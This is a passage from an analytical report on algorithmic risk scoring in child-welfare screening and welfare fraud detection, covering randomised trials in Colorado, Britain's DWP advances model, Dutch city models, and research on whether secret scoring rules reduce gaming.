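A smaller racial gap doesn't mean better decisions, because workers could close it by missing more Black children in danger or by investigating more white families needlessly. Cheng and colleagues found that the score was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained on. But they also found that workers had a different aim. Workers cared a great deal about whether a child was safe today, while the model predicts outcomes two years ahead and doesn't use what the caller has just alleged.

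### Learning what the tool will do

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. One screener was reviewing a family with several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health services. Before running the tool, the screener said, "I know [the score] is gonna be high." The score was 20, but the screener still wanted to close the report. A judge had asked for someone to look into the family, but the child was already in custody, so a home visit would have achieved little.

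This screener had learned how the tool behaves and used that knowledge sensibly, but screeners can also be wrong about the tool. Most of those interviewed thought it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and one said that being on welfare raised the score. According to the county's documentation, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families. A supervisor suggested that both could be true, because families on benefits also tend to have other records that raise the score. But a screener who then discounts the score of every family on welfare would be correcting for something the model may already have accounted for.

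Newer staff may depart from the score less. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool with those who arrived afterwards. Given similar reports and the same displayed score, the experienced screeners sent more families for investigation and followed the score less closely. Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that experience made screeners better at compensating for the software fault, so the newcomers may have been no more easily misled, even though they followed the score more closely. As staff leave, however, Allegheny will eventually have no screeners who have done the job without a score.

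### A trial with 4,681 children

None of the Allegheny studies could compare similar families randomly assigned to have a score or not. In the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a trial in a large Colorado county that did. The county's tool resembles Allegheny's current one and relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. About 14% of children with a score of 15 are removed from home within two years, compared with 48% of those with a score of 20.

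Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone read the allegation aloud, someone looked up the score, and the team discussed the case until it agreed. The teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and the tool showed scores for only one of them. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers followed them through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report.

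Children in the group where teams had the scores made 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children rather than 17. Yet teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and in both groups a child's score was almost unrelated to whether the team investigated.

Grimon and Mills think the teams chose better among children with similar scores. When the teams had seen a score, the children whose reports they closed later suffered less harm, which suggests they were closing safer cases. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

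The meeting notes offer some support for the researchers' idea that a score saves teams time searching files, which they can then spend on what has changed in a family. Teams with a score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes.

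The teams may also have been trying to send investigators where they would make the most difference, which is not always where the model predicts the highest risk. A child with a score of 20 is at high risk, but 30% of such children had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might add little.

This explanation is plausible, but the notes aren't enough to establish it. Seeing a score, whatever its value, might have reminded the teams to think about history. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

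### How firm is the 21%?

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. They also register in advance which outcomes they will measure, so they can't pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

| Outcome | Difference with the tool | p-value | Registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority hospital visits | 13% fewer | 0.112 | Yes |
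| Injury visits | 21% fewer | 0.068 | Yes |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 44% fewer | 0.063 | Yes |
| Index combining six kinds of visit | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 | The six kinds, but not how to combine them |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 60% fewer | 0.004 | No |

Grimon and Mills had committed to less in advance for their more impressive results. The 90% confidence interval for injuries runs from 2% to 39% fewer visits. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 43% fewer to 2% more. The result for the worst 1% is much stronger statistically, but it depends on a difference of about 20 children.

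There are good reasons to take the findings seriously. All six kinds of visit fell, and most other ways of combining them give similar results. The least favourable, a simple count of visits, shows a 13% drop with a p-value of 0.10. Lower-priority visits, which have less to do with maltreatment, didn't fall.

The randomisation also went wrong in places. The team that ran the tool accidentally overwrote some households' assignments, so the researchers had to exclude 238 children. A later correction moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. If those 80 had all had the lowest possible level of harm, the estimated effect on the index would shrink by about a fifth, and its p-value would rise to 0.10. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a small change in the data could make the result statistically insignificant by the usual standard.

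The evidence on race is even more limited. Without scores, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap was 60 percentage points according to the paper's text, but 43 according to its regression table. With scores, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, some subgroups had little more than 20, and the preregistered analysis found no statistically significant change.

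### Would the score alone have done better?

State law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids one for others, so the trial couldn't include a group in which the score alone determined which allegations were investigated. Grimon and Mills instead worked out the best results that such a rule could have achieved.

For the group of children whose scores workers did not see, the researchers considered what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. If workers' choices were unrelated to the score, the workers and the rule would each select 30 of every 100 children, but only about 9 children would be selected by both. Following the rule would therefore replace about 21 of the workers' 30 choices with other children.

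No one can know what would have happened to those 42 children under the rule. For the 21 that the rule would drop, the researchers assumed that missing an investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For the 21 it would add, they tried a range of benefits. If each added investigation lowered a child's harm index by 0.2 standard deviations, the average over all 100 children would fall by 0.042, slightly less than the 0.05 that workers achieved with the tool. Larger assumed benefits improve the rule's result less than one might expect, because many of these children had no harmful hospital visits to prevent.

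Workers with the tool did better than this best case under the benefits Grimon and Mills consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. They write in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation", which is a stronger claim than the estimates for children's health can support. The claim has better support on equality, because the rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

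The study also examined whether the county should require an investigation at the top of the scale, as Allegheny does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was much higher than average without the tool but only slightly higher with it. Teams using the tool seem to have caught most of the dangerous cases in this group without a default, so adding one would have led to more investigations for little gain. But this comparison also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

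### What workers said when they saw the number

Another Colorado county, Douglas, let researchers record its teams at work soon after it introduced a similar tool. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see scores, and the researchers don't say how many of the reports went to those teams.

Teams in Douglas County were supposed to discuss a report first and look at the score afterwards. Some made a game of guessing the score. One worker guessed 8 and another suggested 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the first worker decided to "stick with 8". The teams generally expected a long history to produce a high score, and they were often right. They also expected parents' criminal records to raise it, but the model didn't use them.

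Workers made little use of scores in the middle of the range. One team that couldn't decide about a family looked up the score, found an 8, and still couldn't decide. A worker called 12 "a very neutral number", and another called the middle scores useless. The screen also showed how likely removal was at each score, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

When a very high or low score contradicted the team's judgement, the team usually found reasons to discount it. Workers closed one report with a score of 19 because, they said, the parents' drug problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. That decision may well have been right, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that agreed with the team's decision, even though the tool's faults apply to those scores too.

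The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the second, the team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because colleagues already had another report about the same child. After seeing the score of 20, a worker no longer felt comfortable closing it, so the team contacted those colleagues and proposed investigating the two reports together.

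Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. The odds of an investigation at a score of 15 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds at a score of 5.

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-authored the transcript study. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases but did not close more of the low-risk ones. Both changed decisions in the transcripts fit that pattern. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, and that the trial was too small to detect effects on the children.

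The pandemic and the trial's design both contributed to the problem. The Douglas trial randomised each day's teams rather than households, so a team could review a family without a score in March and with one in June. If the odds were even each time, a family with three reports had a one in eight chance that no team would see its score. This left few families for measuring what happens without the tool.

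### Better choices that leave the totals alone

A score could prevent injuries without leading to more investigations of high-scoring children, as an invented example shows. Of 100 reported children, 50 have high scores and 50 have low ones, and 20 of the 100 are in real danger.

| | High-scoring children investigated | Low-scoring children investigated | Children in danger reached |
|---|---|---|---|
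| Without the tool | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| With the tool | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 16 of 20 |

In each half, the teams investigated two endangered children in place of two safe ones. This changed eight decisions but not the investigation rates, so anyone who looked only at the rates would think the teams had ignored the tool.

If better choices about whom to investigate explain all of the 21% drop in injury visits that Grimon and Mills found, many decisions must have changed, even though investigation rates stayed flat. The drop amounts to 34 fewer visits per 1,000 children. Suppose the tool changed the decision for 100 of those 1,000 children, with 50 gaining an investigation and 50 losing one. Each new investigation would then have to prevent about 0.7 injury visits. The average child in the group without scores had only 0.17, so the teams would have had to find 50 children with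 four times the usual number of injury visits and prevent all of those visits.

That is hard to believe. It is more plausible if the tool changed several hundred decisions, which is possible because the average child in the trial had more than two reports. The tool may also have helped teams direct other services better. But the simplest explanation is that the true effect is well below 21%, since the confidence interval includes much smaller effects.

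The two Colorado studies are therefore harder to reconcile than they first appear. If teams everywhere changed their minds as rarely as those in the Douglas transcripts, a large drop in injuries would be close to impossible. When teams saw the score may matter a lot. In Grimon and Mills's county they saw it before they deliberated, so it could shape the whole conversation, whereas in Douglas County they saw it when they had more or less decided, and people are reluctant to reopen a decision. The transcripts also wouldn't show any earlier influence, such as workers paying more attention to the family's history because they expected to see a score.

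Allegheny's screeners, like those in Douglas County, made their assessment before they ran the tool, but their decisions still moved noticeably towards the score. But unlike the two Colorado counties, Allegheny had a default for the highest scores, and a supervisor had to give reasons for overriding it. Of the four ways that staff can respond to a score, Allegheny's record looks most like partial deference and the Douglas transcripts look most like token compliance, with some compensation in both.

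### A trial that could settle it

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Colorado trial with more children and a single main outcome, registered in advance. Injury visits would be the obvious choice. Judging by the precision of the first trial, researchers would need about 11,500 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a 21% drop in these visits. If the true drop is half that, they would need about 46,000 children and would have to recruit several counties.

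The trial should assign households at random to four groups. Teams would see no score for the first group, the score before the discussion for the second, and the score only after writing down a provisional decision for the third. For the fourth, they would see a short summary of the family's history with no number. If the summary prevented as many injuries as the score, the benefit would come from the reminder, not the prediction. If the score helped only when teams saw it early, that would explain much of why the two Colorado counties look so different.

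Even this wouldn't show whether workers are right when they depart from the score. To find out, a county would have to take the high-scoring reports that its teams wanted to close and send investigators to a random half of them. If the children in that half later had fewer injuries than the others, the teams had been closing cases they should have investigated. If there was no difference, closing the cases had spared families a needless visit. No county should run the reverse experiment and withhold investigations that its workers think a child needs, so the evidence on low scores will always be weaker.

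## Do fraud flags find errors or steer investigators towards them?

The Colorado researchers learned how a score affected decisions by hiding it from some teams. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud score from every caseworker who reviews a request for a Universal Credit advance. A fraud score that staff can see may become self-confirming, because they look harder at flagged claims and find more wrong with them, and the agency then retrains the model on what they found.

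Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claims, and 300 claims in each group contain a mistake, usually a small one such as a forgotten £40 savings account. A quick review finds a third of the mistakes and a long review finds two thirds. The model happens to flag the first group, so staff give those claims the long review and the others the quick one. They record mistakes in 200 claims in the first group and 100 in the second, and a model retrained on these records predicts that the first group errs twice as often. In the earlier example of two districts, the agency could fix the problem by training only on claims it had checked. That wouldn't help here, because staff checked all 2,000.

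The British department learned that the depth of a review affects how much fraud it finds. Neil Couling, who runs its fraud work, described this to MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). The department had suspended some controls during the pandemic, and when staff went back over the cases, he was puzzled that they found so little fraud. Analysts told him that the reviews behind the official fraud statistics were much more detailed. The department then built Targeted Case Review, which applies the analysts' method to existing Universal Credit claims.

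According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed under this programme in 2024–25 were incorrect; the department had expected 24%. By December 2025 Couling put the rate at about 28%. He said the programme had started with a partial version of the review and now ran the full one, with more experienced staff. The department may also have become better at choosing claims, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of longer reviews alone. Still, a model trained on these results would learn partly from how staff did the reviews.

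### Caseworkers who don't know why they have a case

Claimants had to attend an interview before the department paid an advance, until it had the advances model and its other data checks. Now a caseworker reviews each high-scoring request and approves or declines it, usually within a day. These requests are mixed with control cases, which are a random sample of low-scoring requests. Couling told the committee that the control cases stop assessors from thinking that a fraud case is coming and that they had "better be on the lookout for that".

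In the example of the two groups, this design would solve the problem. Caseworkers who can't tell flagged claims from the rest have no reason to review them for longer, so they would find mistakes equally often in both groups.

The random cases also give the department a baseline for the model. The Department for Work and Pensions says that caseworkers were 2.9 times as likely to judge a flagged request fraudulent as one from a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of each kind. If half the sample were high-risk, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate for flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

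It publishes the ratio but not the two refusal rates. The department estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or 7.5%, which gives a rough ceiling for those rates. If caseworkers refused 7.5% of the random sample, they would have refused about 22% of flagged requests and approved nearly four in five. The true rates could be different, because the £60 million counts money rather than requests and covers only what got past the department's checks.

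The department doesn't seem to treat the random sample as a measure of fraud. Its most senior official told the committee in a letter that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and inferred the level of fraud from its wider statistics (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). A one-day check may be too shallow to measure fraud, but the figure of 2.9 depends on the same checks.

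### Where caseworkers disagreed with the model

The department's figures for 2024–25 suggest that caseworkers did not simply approve the model's choices. Each number below is a group's rate divided by the reference group's rate, so 2 means twice as often.

| Group | Reference group | How often the model flagged a request | How often a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
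| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Caseworkers approved most of the model's more extreme selections. If they had refused flagged requests regardless of their content, every number in the last column would be close to 1. Pensioners can normally claim Universal Credit only if they have a younger partner, and Couling said the model was flagging too many of these legitimate couples. (People over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is unreliable.) Retraining the model on the caseworkers' decisions should lower these couples' scores rather than reinforce the flags.

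The department uses an odd test for these numbers, counting a result as good if both are above 1 or both are below 1. By that test the result for couples is good, even though the model flagged them almost as often as single people and those flags led to refusal only about a quarter as often as flags on single people. An agency that wanted its flags to be equally worthwhile in every group would probably flag fewer couples.

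Under the test, the result for non-UK nationals is also a problem, although flags on their requests led to refusal about as often as flags on anyone else's. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* likewise describes them as over-referred. The similar refusal rates could mean that more of their requests really were ineligible, or that caseworkers, who see the claimant's details, were also more suspicious of non-UK nationals. After visiting the department, IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The model could still flag non-UK nationals more often by using other details that correlate with nationality.

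The figures predate a retraining that the department promised in July 2025. In July 2026 it sent the committee a newer assessment of the model, according to the parliamentary record of DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

### What hiding the score leaves exposed

Hiding the score from today's caseworkers does not change the past decisions the model was trained on. The department trained it on the outcomes of past requests, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the data included fraud referrals, which are cases that someone already suspected. If staff used to be harsher on certain claimants, the model may have learned to give those claimants higher risk scores.

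Caseworkers may also guess whether a request has a high score. They know that the department sends them requests for a reason, and if 95 of every 100 have high scores, guessing "high" will nearly always be right. The department hasn't published the actual share. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of requests might also think that one from a 60-year-old looks like the kind the model flags.

A refusal also doesn't prove fraud. A claimant who can't find a tenancy agreement in time may look much like one who has invented a tenancy. If caseworkers refuse both claims, the department counts both flags as correct, and hiding the flags from caseworkers won't reveal the mistake.

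The score still determines who faces a review. Foxglove, a British campaign group, spent three years investigating the department's use of algorithms with a view to suing it. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". That may be true of each review, but two people with the same problem in their files can have different outcomes because only one was reviewed. The National Audit Office notes that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence. For flagged requests that caseworkers approved, the median delay was one day, which is short but matters to somebody who has asked for an advance to buy food.

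### A much larger programme

The advances model has had little direct effect. Schofield reported that it had led caseworkers to refuse about 7,000 requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The department has not said what the model cost (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Targeted Case Review is far bigger. Its roughly 6,000 staff reviewed 900,000 claims in a year.

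In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answers that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gives none of the figures.

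The answer depends on what "directly" means and what counts as an investigation. The advances model sends a request to a caseworker, who may then ask for more information. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), an analysis of 51 freedom of information requests, reports that the department had already drawn this distinction, saying that the model marks advance requests as possibly incorrect rather than sending them for fraud investigation. The difference is legally important, but a claimant gathering bank statements may not notice it.

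Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, which leaves open whether they will know which claims the model chose. This matters more in a long review than in a one-day check, because staff have more time to keep looking until they find something.

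The department will also need to compare flagged claims with randomly selected ones, reviewed just as thoroughly by the same staff. It had expected errors in 24% of claims, counting very small ones, so reviewers could find errors in about a quarter of flagged claims even if the model picked them at random. An error rate of 28% among flagged claims would be only slightly higher.

The department was also developing models covering self-employed earnings, housing costs, undeclared savings and claimants who may be living with an undeclared partner. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says internal documents show disparities between groups in these pilots too. Couling told MPs it wasn't clear that machine learning could tackle fraud, because fraudsters don't tend to follow an obvious pattern.

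### Showing the flag to half the reviewers

The department could find out what a visible flag does by taking 2,000 flagged claims and showing the flag to reviewers for a random half. A specialist team would then examine all 2,000 in more depth, without knowing about the flags or the first reviewers' decisions. The results might look like this:

| | Flag hidden | Flag visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
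| Claims with a serious error, according to the specialists | 200 | 200 |
| Serious errors the first reviewers found | 120 | 150 |
| Sound claims the first reviewers rejected | 30 | 70 |

In this invented case, the flag both helps reviewers find 30 more real errors and steers them into rejecting 40 more sound claims. Someone who looked only at the rise in rejections, from 150 to 220, might conclude that the flag had made reviewers much better at their job.

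Reviewers should also record how long they spent on each claim and which documents they asked for. If they found more small errors in flagged claims only because they spent longer on them, the flag would be causing the findings that seem to confirm it. The department should run the same test on low-scoring claims, since a "low risk" label could make reviewers careless. It could use old files to avoid harming anyone, though reviewers then couldn't ask claimants for anything new.

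### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated those with high scores. Journalists who later obtained the model found that it used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' own impressions of the person. The city had trained it on some 12,700 past investigations.

The British design would not have fully protected people in Rotterdam. A caseworker there could change a client's score by recording a poor impression of them. A higher score made an investigation more likely, and the result could become training data for the next model. This can happen even if the investigator never sees the score. Rotterdam stopped using the model after the city's court of audit warned that it could produce biased results.

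Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with a model called Smart Check. It scored new applications before the city had paid anything and used only 15 inputs, leaving out nationality and gender. In tests on old cases, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers gave some cases more weight in training until the gap shrank.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city ended the project. The pilot shows that correcting a model on old investigation records may not correct it for the people it will score. It isn't evidence that applicants had adapted to the model, because new applicants may differ from the people the city had investigated before.

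### Claimants who change their answer

The best evidence on how claimants respond to targeted attention comes from New Mexico, though they were responding to a message, not a score. People who claim unemployment benefit there must say each week whether they have worked. For three weeks in 2016, researchers randomly assigned 9,833 claimants to see either no message or a pop-up after reporting no earnings. Some pop-ups, for example, said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported accurately, while others warned of checks or penalties. Each week, an algorithm also scored every claimant from 1 to 100 for the risk of a fraudulent claim.

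Across all claimants, the pop-ups made no statistically significant difference. Among those with scores of 80 or more, claimants in the message group disclosed work in 7.1% of weekly claims, compared with 3.5% in the other group. Messages about other people's honesty, harm to others, checks and penalties had a reliable effect, but a plain reminder to report earnings did not.

The score therefore seems to have identified people who had something to disclose. The researchers had too few audits to check whether individual answers were true, but they assigned the pop-ups at random, so the difference is good evidence that the pop-ups caused more people to report work. The 5,440 pop-ups shown to high-scoring claimants led to only about $23,000 in extra declared earnings, or roughly $4 per pop-up. The effect might also fade, since claimants saw the same message every week.

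If an agency retrained its model after sending such messages, it could stop messaging people who declared their earnings only because of the messages, the same problem as in the earlier example of preventive visits.

### Claimants who give up

Other people may respond by not claiming. At the committee's 2025 hearing, the MP Anna Dixon, who chairs a parliamentary group on carers, said that some working carers she had met had decided not to claim carer's allowance out of fear. Many carers had built up large debts after the department overpaid them, and some felt that it had pursued them as criminals. This testimony is second-hand and concerns a benefit where the department acts on earnings data from the tax authority. It shows how fear of checks can deter people from claiming, but it doesn't show the effect of risk scores.

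An anxious claimant might instead send far more documents than anyone asked for. That could backfire, because a reviewer with two years of bank statements has more chances to find a forgotten £50 than one with two months. Nobody seems to have measured how often claimants do this, or whether a flag makes it more likely.

Withdrawals could make a model look better than it is. Suppose the department flags 100 honest claimants and ten give up when it asks for more paperwork. If staff record those ten as refusals, the model appears to have been right about 10% of the people it flagged. Currie and Spring cite a parliamentary answer from 2022 about another of the department's teams, which chose claims by matching data rather than using the advances model. The team had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221. The department was dealing with organised fraud at the time, so many of the claims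 that weren't reinstated may have been false. The totals don't show how many belonged to people who were still waiting or had stopped replying.

### Is gaming rare or just unseen?

There is very little direct evidence of claimants gaming a fraud score. Currie and Spring note that in 2019 the department found advice on social media about how to obtain advances fraudulently, but its model didn't go live until 2022. People who lie on a claim are usually trying to get more money rather than to lower a score. Couling said that fraudsters claim to be disabled because it brings more money, and so "hide among" people who really are. He offered this as a reason why a model may flag many honest disabled people, though in the advances figures the department's model flagged claimants who reported an illness much less often than other claimants.

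Misreporting does depend on what the department can check. Officials told the committee that overpayments due to earnings from employment were almost zero, because employers report wages every month through the tax system. The losses were in self-employed and other self-reported earnings. Theories of gaming would predict this pattern, but it would happen even without a risk score.

The sceptics are probably right that gaming is rare among ordinary claimants, who don't know what goes into the score (the department withholds this to avoid helping fraudsters) and will mostly ask for an advance only once or twice. But a gang using stolen identities can send in many requests, notice which ones the department pays and copy those. If it succeeds, its requests get low scores and nobody reviews them, except for the few that land in the random sample. Gaming by organised fraudsters could therefore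 be common without leaving much trace.

The department may already have the data to see whether applicants adapt their answers to the risk scores. Someone whose request a caseworker has declined can make another, so the department could look at which answers people change the second time, whether their scores fall, and whether later checks confirm the new answers. Only the later checks could distinguish a corrected typing error from a better lie, since both would lower the score. The published analysis can't show these changes because the analysts kept only one request, chosen at random, from each claimant who had made several.

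## Does keeping the scoring rule secret prevent gaming?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has published an official record of its advances model, but withheld the model's name, its design and nearly everything about the training data. It cited section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it would make crime harder to prevent or detect.

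The department gave a similar reason for not publishing an earlier fairness analysis. Think Digital Partners' *DWP criticised for lack of transparency around automation and AI use* (2024) reports that the department saw no immediate concerns of discrimination in the results, but feared that publishing details would let fraudsters "understand how the model operates". A gang that knew which answers lower a score could put them on every false request. UKAuthority reports that the National Audit Office has acknowledged the difficulty, and describes the department as having to balance openness against tipping people off.

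### What secrecy costs

A claimant can't correct an out-of-date record if nobody tells them that the score uses it. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking a model for bias, which is the main complaint of campaigners such as Foxglove. After a critical report by MPs, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department released figures by age, nationality and reported illness in July 2025.

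A fraudster could try to use those figures by inventing an illness, since the model flagged people who reported one about a third as often as others. But that is an average over many different requests, so adding an illness to a particular request might not lower its score. The promised retraining could also change the pattern.

Other disclosures are even less useful to fraudsters. The department revealed how few requests the model led caseworkers to refuse. Trendall puts the refusals at less than 0.2% of requests. Nobody can use that figure to cheat, but it allowed a researcher at the Public Law Project to question whether the tool was proportionate.

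Details that agencies keep secret also leak. Allegheny County's screeners reran their tool to learn how it worked, and American tax professionals claim to know the main features of the secret audit score. How often the department uses the British model is withheld from the official record, but Big Brother Watch puts the figure at almost a million requests a year.

A determined fraudster may be able to work out a secret scoring rule without a leak. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An honest borrower who applied once would have learned almost nothing about the rule.

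### When people have to guess the rule

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues study an agency that designs a rule to withstand gaming and then hides it. They define the price of opacity as the agency's error rate when people respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

The invented poverty benefit shows why this loss can be large. There were ten households at every score, and each could falsely lower its score by up to ten points. A published cutoff of 37 therefore admitted exactly the deserving households, those whose true scores were 47 or below.

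Now suppose the agency hides the cutoff and households guess 38. Those between 39 and 47 lower their scores to 38 and miss the real cutoff by one point. Those already at 38 do nothing because they think they qualify. The agency therefore rejects all 100 deserving households between 38 and 47, even though the guessed and real cutoffs give different results only for the ten at 38. If households guessed 36 instead, only the ten at 47 would lose out, because they would think the cutoff was beyond their reach.

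Hiding the rule can also help the agency. If the agency had ignored gaming and set the cutoff at 47, publishing the cutoff would let in 100 undeserving households. If the cutoff were secret and households guessed 48, the ones trying to cheat would stop a point short, and the agency would make no mistakes. So secrecy can prevent errors when the agency hasn't allowed for gaming, though it can ruin a rule that already does.

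Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule causes more errors than publishing it whenever hiding it changes the decision for more than twice the share of people the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it changes the decision for 12%. Hiding it can correct at most 5%, so at least 7% must be new mistakes. All the changes are from acceptance to rejection, because people who know the rule never fall just short by accident.

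They also ran simulations using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. Each simulated borrower guessed the rule from other people's results. When borrowers had few results to learn from, hiding a gaming-resistant rule raised its error rate by about nine percentage points, and the hidden rule refused about half the deserving borrowers whom an open rule would have approved. Even when each borrower had 4,096 results, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about four points.

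Borrowers might suffer most when the results of their contacts on the site's social network mislead them about the rule. In one simulated case, a borrower deserved a loan and would have got one by changing nothing. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and lost the loan. The borrowers' responses were assumed, so this isn't evidence of how often real people make such mistakes.

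### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Björkegren and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. An app recorded how participants used their phones, including calls, texts and battery charging. It imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders, who use such data to decide how much to lend.

In the first of the experiment's three steps, the researchers recorded people's ordinary phone use, with no reward for changing it. Next, to measure how hard each behaviour was to change, they offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text or call would bring about 29 extra outgoing texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls.

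Finally, they offered each person up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that the person had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. They randomly varied which rule the app used to guess and whether people could see that rule. One rule came from a standard prediction method, and the other took into account how hard each behaviour was to change.

People in the hidden condition learned only what the app was predicting and what they could earn, while the others also saw the formula. The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example that starts at 200 shillings, subtracts one for every ten texts sent and another for every ten evening texts, and adds five for every ten calls made. A calculator on the phone let people try out different amounts.

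The researchers compared what people received under each rule with what they should have received, given their real characteristics. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. If an agency replaced a hidden standard rule with an open resistant one, error would rise by 9.3%, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 18%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at about 8%. Both estimates compare two different rules. For the resistant rule alone, disclosure raised the error by about 11%.

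When neither rule was secret, the gaming-resistant rule had an 11% lower error than the standard rule (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

### Giving less weight to what is cheap to change

A standard method gives the most weight to whatever predicted best in the old data. The gaming-resistant method also accounts for how much people will change each behaviour once it earns them money.

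Suppose an agency uses two measures to estimate how much help people need, with weights that must add up to 1. Both measures are right on average, but the error variance is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Nobody can change the second measure, but half the people can inflate the first. They inflate it by four units times its weight, because a heavier weight makes the effort more worthwhile.

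If nobody inflated anything, the best weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. But with those weights, half the people inflate the first measure by 3, which raises their payments by 2.25. The agency can subtract the average gain of 1.125 from everybody's payment, but this leaves the people who inflated the measure overpaid by 1.125 and the honest ones underpaid by the same amount.

| Weight on the first measure | Weight on the second | Squared error with no gaming | Squared error with gaming |
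|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

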